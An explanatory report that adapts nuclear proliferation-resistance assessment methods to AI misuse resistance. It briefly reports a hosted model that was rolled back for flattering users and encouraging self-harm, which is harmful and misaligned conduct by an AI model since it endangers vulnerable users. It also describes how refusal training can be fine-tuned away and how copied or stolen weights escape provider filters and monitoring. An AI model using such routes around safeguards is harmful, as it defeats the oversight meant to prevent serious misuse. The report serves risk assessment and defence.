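# Misuse Resistance in AI Models and the Methods Used to Assess Nuclear Proliferation Resistance

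## Misuse resistance in AI and proliferation resistance in nuclear energy

In nuclear engineering, proliferation resistance refers to the characteristics of a nuclear energy system (its reactors, its fuel, and the plants that make and process that fuel) that make it harder for a state to use the system to acquire nuclear weapons. Engineers and governments have tried to assess those characteristics since the 1970s and now have published methods for doing so. Misuse resistance, the corresponding idea in artificial intelligence, is the degree to which an AI model and the arrangements around it make it harder for people to use the model for serious harm, such as developing a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. AI researchers have run many experiments on individual protections but have no established counterpart to the nuclear methods.

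### Why civilian nuclear energy is dual-use

Power reactors and nuclear bombs both depend on fissile material, meaning material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The most important kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, too little for most power reactors, so fuel suppliers raise the proportion through enrichment. Enriching uranium much further than a power reactor requires produces highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a weapon. Plutonium builds up in the fuel while a reactor runs. Reprocessing chemically separates it from the spent fuel, usually to make new fuel, but separated plutonium can also be used in a weapon. Much of the worry about proliferation therefore concerns enrichment and reprocessing. The National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013)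 gives the world total as roughly ten enrichment plants and half a dozen reprocessing plants.

A civilian programme gives a state facilities and trained people as well as material, and for years it may be unclear whether they serve civilian or military purposes. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Proliferation and Civilian Nuclear Power* (1980) argues that while every step has a civilian justification, a government can move towards a weapons capability with little risk of a political or military response. Its example is Pakistan, whose deposed leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had reportedly said that he planned to get the bomb through a reprocessing plant under international inspection. By 1979 there were also press reports of a clandestine enrichment plant.

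The same analysts acknowledged that every weapons programme up to 1980 had relied on material and facilities outside international inspection. The Nuclear Energy Research Advisory Committee (NERAC), which advised the US government, reached a similar view in *Technological Opportunities to Increase the Proliferation Resistance of Global Civilian Nuclear Power* (2001). States that wanted weapons had generally preferred to build a dedicated military programme, a route that would stay open even if civilian power reactors were perfectly resistant. The choice of civilian technology had therefore probably had only a modest effect on how fast weapons spread. But some states had used a nominally civilian programme as a pretext for buying technology, or had drawn equipment and staff from one.

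The main institutional response to the risk of proliferation is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which NERAC's draft of October 2000 describes as a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of their civilian nuclear activities. In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear power, and the five recognised nuclear powers undertake to work towards eliminating their own weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use through inspections and material accounting, known as international safeguards. These covered 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA has authority only to detect violations, and the United Nations Security Council and individual governments are responsible for responding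 to them.

### Resistance, protection and risk

In 2002, specialists at an IAEA-sponsored workshop in Como, Italy, agreed on a definition of proliferation resistance that the main international methods still use. It defines resistance as the property of a nuclear energy system that hinders a state seeking nuclear explosives from diverting nuclear material, producing it undeclared, or misusing the technology. Diversion means taking material that inspectors know about out of peaceful use. Undeclared production means making material that they do not know about, perhaps by running a known plant in a way its operator has not reported. Misuse of technology can include copying a known plant's equipment in a hidden one. Under the Como definition, the degree of resistance depends on the combination of technical design, operating practice, institutional arrangements and international safeguards, which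 include both features of the system itself and measures that institutions apply from outside.

The adversary in this definition is a state, normally the one that hosts the plant. The Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) covers other adversaries under physical protection, which it defines as the characteristic of a nuclear system that impedes theft and sabotage by terrorists, criminals or any other adversary apart from the host state. The stolen material could be for a bomb or for a device that scatters radioactivity. The host state controls the fences and guards that a thief would have to get past, so its main obstacles are the difficulty of the technical work and the chance that inspectors will notice. The National Research Council committee added that the two problems are hard to separate completely, since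 a host state could more easily divert any material that an outsider could steal.

Methods for assessing physical protection are more mature than those for assessing proliferation resistance. The principles for protecting a reactor from intruders also apply to banks and waterworks, and people were planning defences long before reactors existed. However, much of the work on the physical protection of nuclear facilities is secret because governments treat it as a matter of national security. The published literature on proliferation resistance is far larger, which is one reason to look there first for methods that might transfer to AI.

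Proliferation risk is a broader quantity, and analysts often confuse it with resistance. It has no internationally accepted definition. William Charlton, a nuclear engineer at Texas A&M University, offered one at a workshop that the National Research Council's *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011) records. It works pathway by pathway, a pathway being a sequence of actions by which an adversary could reach its objective. In simplified form:

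Risk = Σ (Lₙ × Pₙ × Cₙ)

Lₙ is the probability, per unit of time, that an adversary attempts pathway *n*. Pₙ is the probability that an adversary who attempts that pathway succeeds without timely detection, and Cₙ is the consequence if it does. The sum runs over all pathways. Resistance mainly lowers P, but it can also lower L, since a state may not attempt a pathway that looks hopeless. Charlton thought L and C were very difficult to estimate, and said that most attempts to understand proliferation risk concentrate on P.

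If two equally capable countries operate the same reactor under the same inspections, their systems have the same resistance. The risk is still different if only one country has a hostile neighbour and a government that wants a bomb. Estimating L for either country requires knowledge of its motives and politics, which reactor engineering can't provide. The Generation IV International Forum leaves that job to national threat-assessment bodies. Its own evaluations are "contingent on the challenge occurring", meaning that they assume an attempt is made and assess how the system would hold up.

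Proliferation resistance has always meant making proliferation harder, not impossible. NERAC called it "a matter of degree, not an absolute attribute". Charlton told the 2011 workshop that a state can eventually proliferate and that the question is how much time it needs. The later National Research Council committee agreed that a highly motivated and technically capable state will be able to overcome the barriers.

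Delay is valuable because it gives other people time to act. If diversion takes longer and is harder to hide, inspectors have a better chance of detecting it while governments can still respond. Bragin, Carlson and Leslie make the same argument in *Building Proliferation-Resistance into the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* about breakout, which is a state's open abandonment of its non-proliferation commitments. Technical barriers make breakout slower and more difficult, and that prospect may deter a government from starting. The value of a barrier therefore depends partly on whether anyone is watching and able to respond, which will matter a good deal for AI models that run on their users' own computers.

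### Where the nuclear methods came from

Two large studies reported in 1980. One was the American Nonproliferation Alternative Systems Assessment Program, whose summary volume is the Department of Energy report with the Pakistani example. It drew on more than fifty separate studies by national laboratories, companies and universities. The other was the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which began in 1977 on an American initiative and grew to include 66 countries by the time it finished. Its working groups met 134 times, according to Skjoldebrand's *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation*. The participants had agreed in advance that the study would be technical and its results would not be binding.

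The analysts in the American study judged some fuel cycles more resistant than others, and favoured leaving spent fuel in storage over any arrangement that involved highly enriched uranium or pure plutonium. The participants in the international study declined to rank fuel cycles, and thought institutions would probably matter more than technology. According to the Generation IV International Forum, both studies found that no technological arrangement would be immune to misuse by a state determined to have a weapon. Both were mainly looking for sensible ways to develop nuclear power, rather than trying to build a method of evaluation.

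Analysts tried more formal methods from the late 1970s through the 1980s, and interest revived in the mid-1990s, when the United States had to decide what to do with its surplus weapons plutonium. In 1999 the Department of Energy and NERAC set up a task force on technological opportunities to increase proliferation resistance, known as TOPS, which published its final report in January 2001. Its members listed barriers to proliferation and used the list to compare several reactor systems, a first attempt that they acknowledged was incomplete. They warned against treating the results of such methods as definitive, quantitative assessments, because analysts weight the factors by judgment. They still called for better methods, and suggested spending perhaps $2 million on them in the first year.

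Two international efforts followed, and both are still the usual points of reference. The Generation IV International Forum, through which governments cooperate on future reactor designs, set up a working group in December 2002. The group issued a full method in 2006, tried it on an example design for a sodium-cooled fast reactor, and published the revised version, Revision 6, in 2011. Analysts who use it define the threats, trace the pathways open to each adversary, and estimate how the system would respond. The Generation IV method is the most natural candidate for comparison with AI because it is built around what an adversary would have to do.

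The IAEA's effort is the International Project on Innovative Nuclear Reactors and Fuel Cycles, or INPRO. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for the Evaluation of Innovative Nuclear Reactors and Fuel Cycles* (2003), the project grew out of an invitation from the Agency's General Conference in 2000. It began work in 2001. INPRO has a wider purpose than the Generation IV group. It assesses whether a country's nuclear energy system is sustainable in the long term, and proliferation resistance is one of the six areas it covers, along with areas such as economics and waste. According to the IAEA's *Assessment Methodology for Innovative Nuclear Energy Systems*, the goal is to check whether the system meets all of the method's criteria, and one likely result is a list of places where it needs improvement.

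*Updating and Enhancing the INPRO Proliferation Resistance Methodology for Better Sustainability Assessments* (Scherer, Ardhammar and colleagues, 2023) describes a revised manual for this area that keeps the Como definition but drops the phrase "proliferation risk", partly to match the Generation IV group's usage. Progress has been slow, and the IAEA's *NES Series under preparation* (2025) still listed the manual as an unfinished draft in February of that year.

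### AI models and three ways of protecting them

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts billions of these weights until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The weights contain whatever the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and computers powerful enough to run them can use the model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to make a model helpful and to train it to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can use it to train the model to stop refusing.

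Who holds the weights therefore matters a great deal. The provider of a hosted, or closed-weight, model keeps the weights on its own servers, and people use the model over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them privately and change them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing it.

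Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model is in roughly the position of a host state in nuclear proliferation, with the whole system and as much time as they like to work on it. A user of a hosted model is more like the other kind of nuclear adversary, an outsider who has to get past a facility's security. The parallel is loose because a host state has usually signed a treaty and let inspectors in, and a person with a downloaded model has done neither.

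Three kinds of protection come up again and again in the AI literature:

- Tamper-resistant safeguards are an attempt to build protections into an open-weight model so that they survive tampering, which means changing the weights or internal workings so that the protections stop working. Developers try to do this by training the model in ways that make harmful fine-tuning slow or expensive.
- Capability removal goes after the dangerous knowledge itself. A developer can filter it out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, or try to suppress it afterwards, which researchers call unlearning.
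- Deployment controls are the restrictions and checks that a provider applies while people use its model, such as identity checks, filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and monitoring for suspicious use. They depend on the provider running the model. Somebody who runs a downloaded copy can simply switch the filter off.

None of these fully prevents misuse either. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the protections in any model, so in practice tamper resistance can at most make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Charlton said something very similar about states and time, and this similarity is the best reason to think the nuclear methods might be useful here. If protection is a matter of how much effort an adversary needs, it should help to borrow from people who have spent decades trying to estimate it.

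### The word "safeguards" and the question to test

The word "safeguards" has different meanings in the two fields. To a nuclear specialist, safeguards are inspections and material accounting by an outside institution, the IAEA, and they detect violations but do not physically prevent them. Casper and colleagues define a "technical safeguard" as a risk-management technique that uses methods from machine learning research, and several of the techniques they discuss work by changing what is inside the model. They class checks on customers' identities as nontechnical, although such checks have more in common with an inspector's work. "The system has strong safeguards" could therefore mean nearly opposite things in the two fields. It helps to use "international safeguards" for the IAEA's system and "AI safeguard" for any technical or procedural protection against the misuse of a model.

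Differences between the two technologies also make the comparison difficult. Fissile material is scarce and an inspector can weigh it, whereas people can copy a file of model weights to thousands of places within a day. Nuclear analysts also assess designs that may not operate for twenty or thirty years. An assessment of what open-weight AI models enable a person to do could go out of date very quickly, because these models trail the most capable ones by only six to twelve months, according to estimates that Casper and colleagues cite.

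No published study seems to have applied a full nuclear proliferation resistance assessment to an AI model. Any comparison therefore has to draw on separate literatures. One covers the nuclear methods and criticisms of them. The other consists of scattered experiments on resistance to tampering, filtered training data and user monitoring, by researchers who mostly did not have nuclear methods in mind. In the nuclear procedure, analysts list the pathways open to an adversary and judge the barriers along each one. The question is whether this procedure can usefully structure the evidence on these three protections.

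## Features built into a system and measures applied from outside

Under the Como definition, proliferation resistance depends on both engineering and institutions. Nuclear analysts divide these into intrinsic features and extrinsic measures, and they disagree about whether an assessment should cover both. The distinction is also useful for AI models, because someone who has a copy of the weights escapes some protections but not others.

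### What counts as intrinsic and extrinsic

*Application of INPRO Methodology to Fast Reactors and Associated Fuel Cycles*, by Scherer, Bojja and colleagues, gives the definitions the IAEA uses. Intrinsic features "result from the technical design of nuclear energy systems" and include those that make extrinsic measures easier to carry out. Extrinsic measures are a state's non-proliferation commitments and policies, agreements between exporting and importing countries, controls on access to material and plants, verification such as IAEA inspection, and arrangements for dealing with violations.

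Isotopic composition is an intrinsic feature, so nobody has to enforce it. Plutonium from a power reactor contains isotopes that give off heat and stray neutrons, and both make it harder to use in a weapon. Radiation is another intrinsic feature. Spent fuel is so radioactive that workers normally handle it under several metres of water. It is also bulky, and only one or two per cent of it is fissile material. Extracting the plutonium would require large and complicated industrial facilities, according to *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection*, a position paper from the United Kingdom's National Nuclear Laboratory. Treaty commitments and inspections are applied from outside, and they work only while the state honours its commitments and the inspections continue.

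Some intrinsic barriers can be removed or overcome. The Generation IV International Forum describes an intrinsic feature as one that is probably very difficult or impossible to alter, which fits an underground building better than spent fuel, because reprocessing removes the bulk and radiation that protect the fuel. The National Nuclear Laboratory points out that once a plant has separated the plutonium, protecting it depends more on accounting, inspection and guards. A state with sophisticated weapons expertise could probably overcome the isotopic barrier as well.

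The Forum also classes the measuring equipment that inspectors use as extrinsic, even though some of it may be bolted to the floor of the plant. Physical location is therefore a poor guide. A better one is whether the barrier needs an institution to go on doing something. (The Forum itself writes of "extrinsic features", because it keeps the word "measure" for properties of a pathway such as time or cost. Most other authors write "extrinsic measures", so the word has two senses in this literature.)

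### Whether an assessment should count both

A basic principle of INPRO, the IAEA's assessment project, is that built-in features and external measures are both essential and neither is sufficient by itself. Scherer and colleagues compare the 2008 and 2023 versions of the principle, which has hardly changed. The main differences are that "fissile material" has become "nuclear material" and "shall" has become "should", because the IAEA reserves "shall" for its safety standards. The IAEA's *INPRO Collaborative Project* makes clear that meeting the principle does not make a system free of proliferation risk.

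Proliferation resistance assessments include institutions because the adversary is a government acting deliberately. Scherer, Bojja and colleagues contrast this with accidents and system failures, and conclude that an assessor has to consider international commitments and inspections as well as technical parameters. Fast reactors, for example, typically run with reprocessing plants that separate plutonium or uranium, so their fuel cycles contain material that a proliferator would find very attractive. INPRO asks for additional features and measures where the material or technology is more attractive, rather than expecting every country to do without such material. An assessor who ignored inspections could give no credit for much of that extra protection.

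A US Department of Energy project that began in mid-2024 aims instead to make advanced reactors more resistant by changing their designs. Chirayath, Chamberlin and colleagues describe the work in *Proliferation Resistance Assessment Methodology*. They define intrinsic proliferation resistance as the features of a plant's design or material that make weapons-usable material harder to produce, extract or use, and they acknowledge that this departs from the IAEA's definition. Their draft list has twelve attributes. One is the amount of fissile material the reactor produces each year per megawatt of thermal power. Another is the number of items, such as fuel assemblies, that someone would have to remove to obtain a "significant quantity", the IAEA's term for roughly the amount at which a nuclear explosive becomes a possibility.

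The team leaves institutions out for two reasons. First, the project exists to recommend changes to reactor designs, and a designer can change the fuel but not the host country's treaty commitments. Second, the team wants a method that is repeatable and mostly quantitative. Two groups that follow the same written procedure and run the same reactor physics simulation should get similar numbers, but they would find it harder to agree on how diligent inspectors will be in thirty years.

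The National Nuclear Laboratory gives no credit for international safeguards or security when it assesses proliferation resistance, although it accepts that real plants will always have both in full. It aims to compare fuel cycle options openly and consistently, including options for managing the UK's stock of separated plutonium. Operators keep their plants' security details confidential, so a method that required them would be no use in open publications.

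Another reason to concentrate on intrinsic features is that they may be all that anyone knows about a future reactor. The National Research Council committee observed that the institutional arrangements for such a plant do not exist yet, so experts have to make assumptions about the extrinsic measures. The IAEA's *Technical Features to Enhance Proliferation Resistance of Nuclear Energy Systems* (2010) also concentrates on intrinsic features, and surveys several designs without ranking them.

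The dispute is over what the result of an assessment means, since nobody on the intrinsic-only side proposes running reactors without inspectors. Suppose two countries build the same reactor, but only one regularly admits inspectors. Under the IAEA's definition, the two systems have different degrees of resistance, while the Department of Energy project would give them the same values. Those values are fine for a designer choosing between fuels, but they would be misleading if somebody quoted them as the resistance of a working plant in a particular country.

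### How design and inspection depend on each other

Leaving out inspection is also a problem because some design features are valuable mainly for what they allow inspectors to do. The Generation IV International Forum notes that an intrinsic property may work indirectly, by making an extrinsic measure cheaper or more robust. It calls the general quality safeguardability, the ease with which a system can be put under effective and efficient international safeguards. The Forum regards the interaction between the two kinds of barrier as one of the main things an evaluation should study.

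Innovation News Network's *Designing nuclear energy systems with non-proliferation in mind* gives two examples of helpful design: fuel that nobody can reach while the reactor is running, and a building with fewer access points. If a building has two doors instead of ten, inspectors who want to be sure that no fuel has left have fewer places to watch and fewer records to check. But the host state owns the doors and could still take fuel out if nobody watched them, and cameras would leave more gaps in a building with ten doors. The probability of detecting a diversion depends on the doors and the cameras together, so it makes little sense to ask how much each contributes.

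Built-in features can also depend on outside measures. Because spent fuel is radioactive and bulky, a state needs an industrial plant to recover plutonium from it, and the National Nuclear Laboratory points out that such a plant has physical, chemical and radiological signatures that might reveal the project. The radiation makes the work slower and more expensive whether or not anyone is looking, but the signatures help only if someone is there to notice them.

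None of the twelve draft attributes in the Department of Energy project covers how easily inspectors could verify a plant, so two designs could score the same on all twelve and still differ considerably in how easy they are to verify. This gap is odd because the IAEA's definition counts features that help inspectors as intrinsic. INPRO has a separate requirement that a system's features and measures should readily facilitate IAEA safeguards.

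### Which AI protections travel with a copy of the weights

The nuclear distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic barriers has a simple version for AI models. If someone copies a model's weights to a stranger's computer, the barriers that remain in the copy are intrinsic, and all others are extrinsic, even the technical ones.

An output filter that the provider runs on its own servers is the easiest case to classify. It is extrinsic, like an inspector's camera, because it works only while an institution operates it. An outsider who obtains a copy of the model does not get the filter with it.

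Refusal training is harder to classify. It changes the weights, so every copy of the model keeps the refusals. But users can remove them by fine-tuning, so they hardly fit the Forum's description of something very difficult or impossible to alter. Reprocessing also removes an intrinsic barrier, but it requires an industrial plant, while fine-tuning requires a set of examples and some computing power. It seems best to call ordinary refusal training intrinsic but weak, and to treat whether a barrier is copied with the model and how long it lasts as separate questions.

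Tamper-resistance researchers try to make such barriers last. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list "non-fine-tunable models", which nobody could fine-tune to unlock new dangerous capabilities, among the tools that governments might use to restrict AI. They rated the idea's technological readiness as low, their category for tools that lack even functional prototypes.

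Data filtering is built into a model, unlike output filtering. The developer does it once, before training, and every copy of the model has the resulting gap in its knowledge. The nearest nuclear parallel is probably low-enriched uranium, which the National Nuclear Laboratory considers a minimal proliferation risk because a state would have to enrich it much further before using it in a weapon. Similarly, someone who wants to misuse a model trained on filtered data has to restore the missing knowledge by training the model on the relevant material or giving it relevant documents. Measuring how much work this takes requires experiments.

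The last case is a model that can run only on particular hardware. Barnett and colleagues list this as a way to make leaked weights difficult to use, and again rate its readiness as low. The restriction would still apply to leaked weights, since it would be part of how the model works. Whether it would stop anyone depends on who can get the hardware. It would achieve very little if shops sold the right chips freely, but it could be a serious obstacle if governments tracked every chip. Like the building with two doors, this is a design feature that owes most of its value to what an institution does with it. The IAEA's wording would classify it as intrinsic, but an assessor who recorded only that would miss the institution's role.

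The same catalogue includes limits on the release of open models and "structured access", or controlled access to a model for a restricted group of users. Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of both as high, meaning that they face no technological hurdles. They rated security for model weights as medium, and gave the lowest rating in the group to the two tools that would still protect a leaked copy, hardware-specific models and non-fine-tunable models. These preliminary estimates from July 2025 concern whether anyone could put a tool into practice rather than how well it would work. They suggest that protection against the misuse of leaked weights was then less mature than protection against leaks.

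### Breakout, release and theft

The National Research Council committee suggested that analysts could assess breakout by "considering only the intrinsic resistance" and removing the barriers that extrinsic measures provide, though it did so in a single sentence in a footnote and gave no worked example. A state that has openly abandoned its commitments no longer cares whether inspectors detect what it is doing, so the assessment can omit the probability of detection and consider only the technical difficulty, the cost, the time and the quality of the material. Intrinsic-only methods therefore come close to describing a state's position after breakout, a use their developers may not have had in mind.

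Even in the nuclear case, this removes slightly too much. The IAEA's definition of extrinsic measures includes arrangements for dealing with violations. Those arrangements matter during breakout, when other governments can still cut off supplies or threaten force.

The committee did not discuss AI, and Barnett and colleagues do not mention breakout, so applying the footnote to model weights is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, the provider's filters, identity checks and monitoring no longer apply to the copies. Barnett and colleagues write that preventing use becomes "very challenging" once weights reach the public or malicious actors. An assessor could disregard every barrier that depends on the provider and judge the rest. A model that relied on a good output filter and ordinary refusal training would have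 little protection left, while one trained on carefully filtered data might have more.

Release and theft of a model's weights leave the same barriers in place, but neither is quite like breakout. A state that breaks out is itself the adversary and has broken a promise. A developer that releases weights usually intends no harm and has time to strengthen the model first. The adversaries are among the people who download the model, most of whom have made no commitment beyond accepting a licence.

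Theft looks more like a failure of physical protection, and the Forum's list of physical protection threats includes the theft of information. Breakout is open by definition, but a thief has good reason to hide the theft, so the developer may not know about it. The developer may also have expected the model to stay on its servers and relied mostly on filters and monitoring, which still work on the hosted service but don't apply to the stolen copy.

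The analogy is weakest after breakout or release. After breakout, other countries face one known government with a limited stock of material, and each month of delay gives them another month to act. Once a model is released, thousands of people may have copies. A barrier that delays each of them by a month does not give anyone time to negotiate with them, but it has some value if it makes some of them give up or if other people use the month to prepare defences.

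Some outside controls also still work after a model's weights leak, because the model needs a computer to run on. Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of measures to monitor or restrict AI work as high for data centres but low for consumer machines. Some outside control might therefore remain over a very large model after a leak, but probably not over a small one that runs on a home computer.

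Removing every extrinsic measure is best understood as a way to find the least protection a model would have. For a model whose weights are already public, that minimum is close to its actual protection. For a hosted model, it describes the protection left after the provider has lost control of the weights, and an assessor would still need separate evidence about how well the provider guards them.

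## How nuclear assessments enumerate acquisition pathways

Analysts must specify a pathway before they can judge its barriers. The Generation IV method has five steps for this: define the threat, divide the nuclear system into elements, identify targets in each element, group similar targets, and construct pathways to them. Analysts then estimate six measures, such as time and cost, to compare the pathways. An omission at one step carries through to all the later ones.

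### Defining the threat

The Generation IV International Forum asks analysts and the sponsors of an evaluation to agree at the outset on the adversary's type, capabilities, objectives and strategy. For proliferation resistance, the adversary is a state without nuclear weapons that controls the facilities and has accepted international safeguards. Its capabilities include technical skills, money, workers, industry, nuclear experience and any uranium or thorium of its own. Its objectives include how many weapons it wants, how reliable they must be and how fast it wants to make them. Analysts normally end the analysis at the first weapon, because acquiring it is a fundamental threshold whatever the state plans to do next.

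A state can divert declared material or misuse a declared facility, and it can conceal either act or do it overtly, which gives four strategies. The overt ones amount to breakout. The fifth strategy is clandestine replication, in which the state makes its material in a hidden facility, possibly a copy of a declared one.

In physical protection assessments, the adversary may be outsiders, an insider such as a disaffected employee, or both working together. Analysts describe the adversary's knowledge, weapons, tools, numbers and tolerance for risk.

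The system under assessment can change a state's capabilities. A country that has never had a reprocessing plant may gain new pathways to a weapon when it builds one. The Forum therefore asks analysts to specify whether they assume the state's capabilities from before or after the new system arrives. A similar question arises with an AI model, which may teach its users some of the skills they need to misuse it.

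The threat definition needs more detail as the design matures, from a simple, stylised adversary for a plant that exists only as a sketch to a specific adversary for one that is about to be built. The Forum also suggests a standard list of threats, called a reference threat set, to make evaluations comparable. A shared list also prevents the common mistake of quoting a result as though it covered a threat that the analysts never considered.

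### A threat that analysts assume will occur

The method assumes that the attempt is made, so it treats a far-fetched threat on the list the same as a likely one, and analysts have no basis for adding the results together. The Forum tells them to report results separately for each threat. Its main protection against a badly chosen list of threats is to involve peer reviewers when the analysts and sponsors choose it.

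Coles, Brothers and colleagues (2009), in *Utility of Social Modeling for Proliferation Assessment*, proposed using political science to inform that selection. They built a Bayesian network from data that Singh and Way had used to test theories about why states seek nuclear weapons. A Bayesian network is a statistical model that updates the probability of one thing as information about others comes in. They then calculated how much each variable reduced the uncertainty about whether a state was acquiring weapons. The most useful variables included energy and steel production, the number of recent military disputes, income per head, and whether the state had a long-standing rival.

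The team described the model as preliminary. Even a good version would mostly help analysts choose which countries to worry about, since a military dispute is little help in predicting which building a government would misuse. But it could make the threat definition less arbitrary without changing the engineering analysis that follows.

### From the plant to a list of targets

Analysts next divide the nuclear energy system into elements. An element may be a whole facility, part of one, several together, or a transport link between them. Analysts also have to decide where the system ends, because a poorly chosen boundary can leave out pathways. A reactor may look fairly resistant by itself, while the plant that processes its spent fuel offers a better opportunity to acquire material.

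An early application of the method also led to this lesson. *An Expert Elicitation Based Study of the Proliferation Resistance* (2010) describes how a team from several US laboratories used the method to evaluate four reactor designs: light-water, heavy-water, gas-cooled and sodium-cooled fast. Members of that team later told the Forum's working group that policymakers should consider the whole architecture around a reactor, including the supply of nuclear material and the handling of spent fuel.

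A target is whatever the adversary would take, misuse or copy. A state could divert nuclear material, misuse equipment and processes, or replicate technology. The main goal at this stage is to list the targets completely.

Material is the easiest kind of target to list completely. Engineers draw flow diagrams early in the design of a plant, and analysts check each stock and flow in them. They include the waste, however dilute, because a patient state might accumulate small amounts over time. Equipment takes more work, since a state can seldom make weapons material by misusing a single machine. Analysts first list equipment by the service it performs, such as irradiation or enrichment, and ignore cost, capacity and difficulty until later so that they don't dismiss anything too early.

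To decide which technology a state might copy, analysts must judge what the system would provide that the state could not easily get elsewhere. These judgments can help governments decide which exports to control. According to the Forum, export controls have been among the more effective ways of detecting hidden production facilities.

Safety engineers do something similar when they look for hazards in a new plant, and the Forum recommends doing both jobs at the same time because they need much of the same information. But it warns that analysts who start from a safety study have to revise its probabilities, because a saboteur may deliberately disable several independent components that would usually be very unlikely to fail together by accident.

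Analysts can start from the flow diagram, which also gives them some assurance that their list of pathways is complete, at least for material. An AI developer has no equivalent diagram of everything its model has learned.

### Grouping targets

A systematic search usually produces far more targets than analysts can study in detail, so they group targets that share important attributes, such as the material's composition, physical form and location. They then study one or two from each group.

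Analysts can choose either a representative target or a bounding one to stand for a group. A representative target is typical of the group, so similar protection would suit the other targets and the results should be about the same. A bounding target is the one analysts expect to give the worst result. If the barriers around it are adequate, those around the rest of the group should be too. The bounding choice is more cautious, but it depends on analysts correctly guessing which target is worst before they do the detailed work.

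Grouping can go wrong when analysts choose the wrong attributes. According to the Forum, if two targets in the same group turn out to have very different results, the analysts have missed an attribute that matters. They can apply this check only to the targets they study, and they group targets to avoid studying most of them. The Forum accepts that no scheme is perfect and expects the categories to improve as analysts gain experience and consult earlier studies.

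### Success sets

A target set is a combination of equipment functions that an adversary needs to misuse or disable together. Once analysts know the target sets, they can look for a success set, which the Forum defines as a minimum set of equipment functions that, if protected, makes the adversary fail for every possible target set. A success set must therefore contain at least one function from each target set, which makes it what mathematicians call a minimal hitting set.

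Suppose that a plant has five functions, A to E, and that analysts have found three target sets:

{A, B}, {B, C} and {A, D}

Protecting A and B, A and C, or B and D defeats all three sets. Protecting C and D does not, because the adversary could still use A and B. Protecting a single function is not enough either, because no function appears in all three sets. A designer can therefore choose among three success sets, and might pick the pair that is cheapest to protect or easiest to inspect.

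The Forum suggests using success sets to design defences against sabotage and to plan international safeguards against undeclared production. They are attractive because a designer does not have to block every action on every pathway. But they guarantee protection only against the target sets that analysts have listed. If the analysts have overlooked a fourth set, {C, E}, protecting A and B is not enough, even though the calculation is correct.

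### Building the pathways

Coles and colleagues summarise a pathway as the combination of a strategy and a target. For a state, a pathway has three stages: acquiring nuclear material in any form, processing it into a form that is ready for a weapon, and fabricating the weapon. Some pathways skip processing because the state acquires material that is ready to use. In most assessments, analysts need not examine fabrication in detail.

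Each stage consists of one or more segments, the individual actions that analysts assess. Internal segments take place inside the declared nuclear energy system, and external segments take place outside it, such as in a hidden processing plant. A pathway may contain both.

Analysts can find the internal segments by going through the list of targets and asking what a state would do with each. There is no such list for external segments, because even a complete inventory of the declared plant doesn't show what a government might build in secret. The Forum says the analyst's challenge is "to creatively search for ways" to combine actions inside the system with actions elsewhere.

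The number of pathways grows quickly as analysts distinguish more options. Six ways of acquiring material and five ways of processing it can be combined in up to thirty ways. If analysts divide each option into three variants, they have eighteen ways of acquiring material, fifteen ways of processing it, and up to 270 combinations. They also have to consider the plant's whole life, from construction to decommissioning, as well as accidents and shutdowns.

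The Forum recommends starting with a coarse analysis to keep the work manageable. At this level, analysts describe a segment by the type and amount of material, where the action takes place and the general kind of inspection that might detect it. They can often list the main pathways by hand and choose representative ones. They may drop a pathway that is clearly not credible, but they must justify and record the decision.

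Analysts refine the segments later, either by splitting them into smaller actions or by describing them more precisely, for example by adding particular inspection instruments and their false-alarm rates. The extra detail makes the estimates more accurate but also increases the number of pathways, so analysts reserve it for the cases that seem to matter most.

The Forum does not prescribe a tool for this. An event tree starts with the adversary's first action and branches wherever events could go differently, such as when inspectors do or do not notice something. Each complete route through the tree is one possible sequence of events. A Markov model represents the attempt as a set of states, such as "material acquired" or "detected", with probabilities of moving from one to another. It is convenient for long attempts that inspectors have repeated chances to detect. Analysts can also run war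 games, which have the advantage that one side plays the adversary and actively looks for a way through while the other responds.

Coarse analysis is also easier to publish. Detailed pathways can contain sensitive information, and the IAEA keeps confidential the concealment strategies it plans against at particular facilities. Analysts can instead sort materials and locations into ranked categories, which hides the details but makes the conclusions more approximate. When those conclusions are too rough to be useful, the Forum recommends a more specific study by an organisation that can protect the information.

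### How complete the list can be

The Forum wants a method of generating pathways that gives analysts confidence they have listed all the credible ones. Structured tools can provide some of that confidence. Analysts who use an event tree have to consider both what happens if an action succeeds and what happens if it fails, and those who search systematically through a flow diagram are unlikely to forget a storage room. Some researchers have also investigated whether fault trees, which work backwards from an undesired event to the combinations of causes that could produce it, could identify every acquisition pathway in a given fuel cycle.

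But a tree contains only the actions that analysts thought to include. It can reveal combinations of those actions that they hadn't noticed, but not a facility or technique that they didn't know about or imagine. Adversaries may invent pathways that the analysts missed. Outside reviewers and earlier studies help by adding other people's ideas, but they don't provide a way to tell when the list is complete.

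### The example sodium fast reactor study

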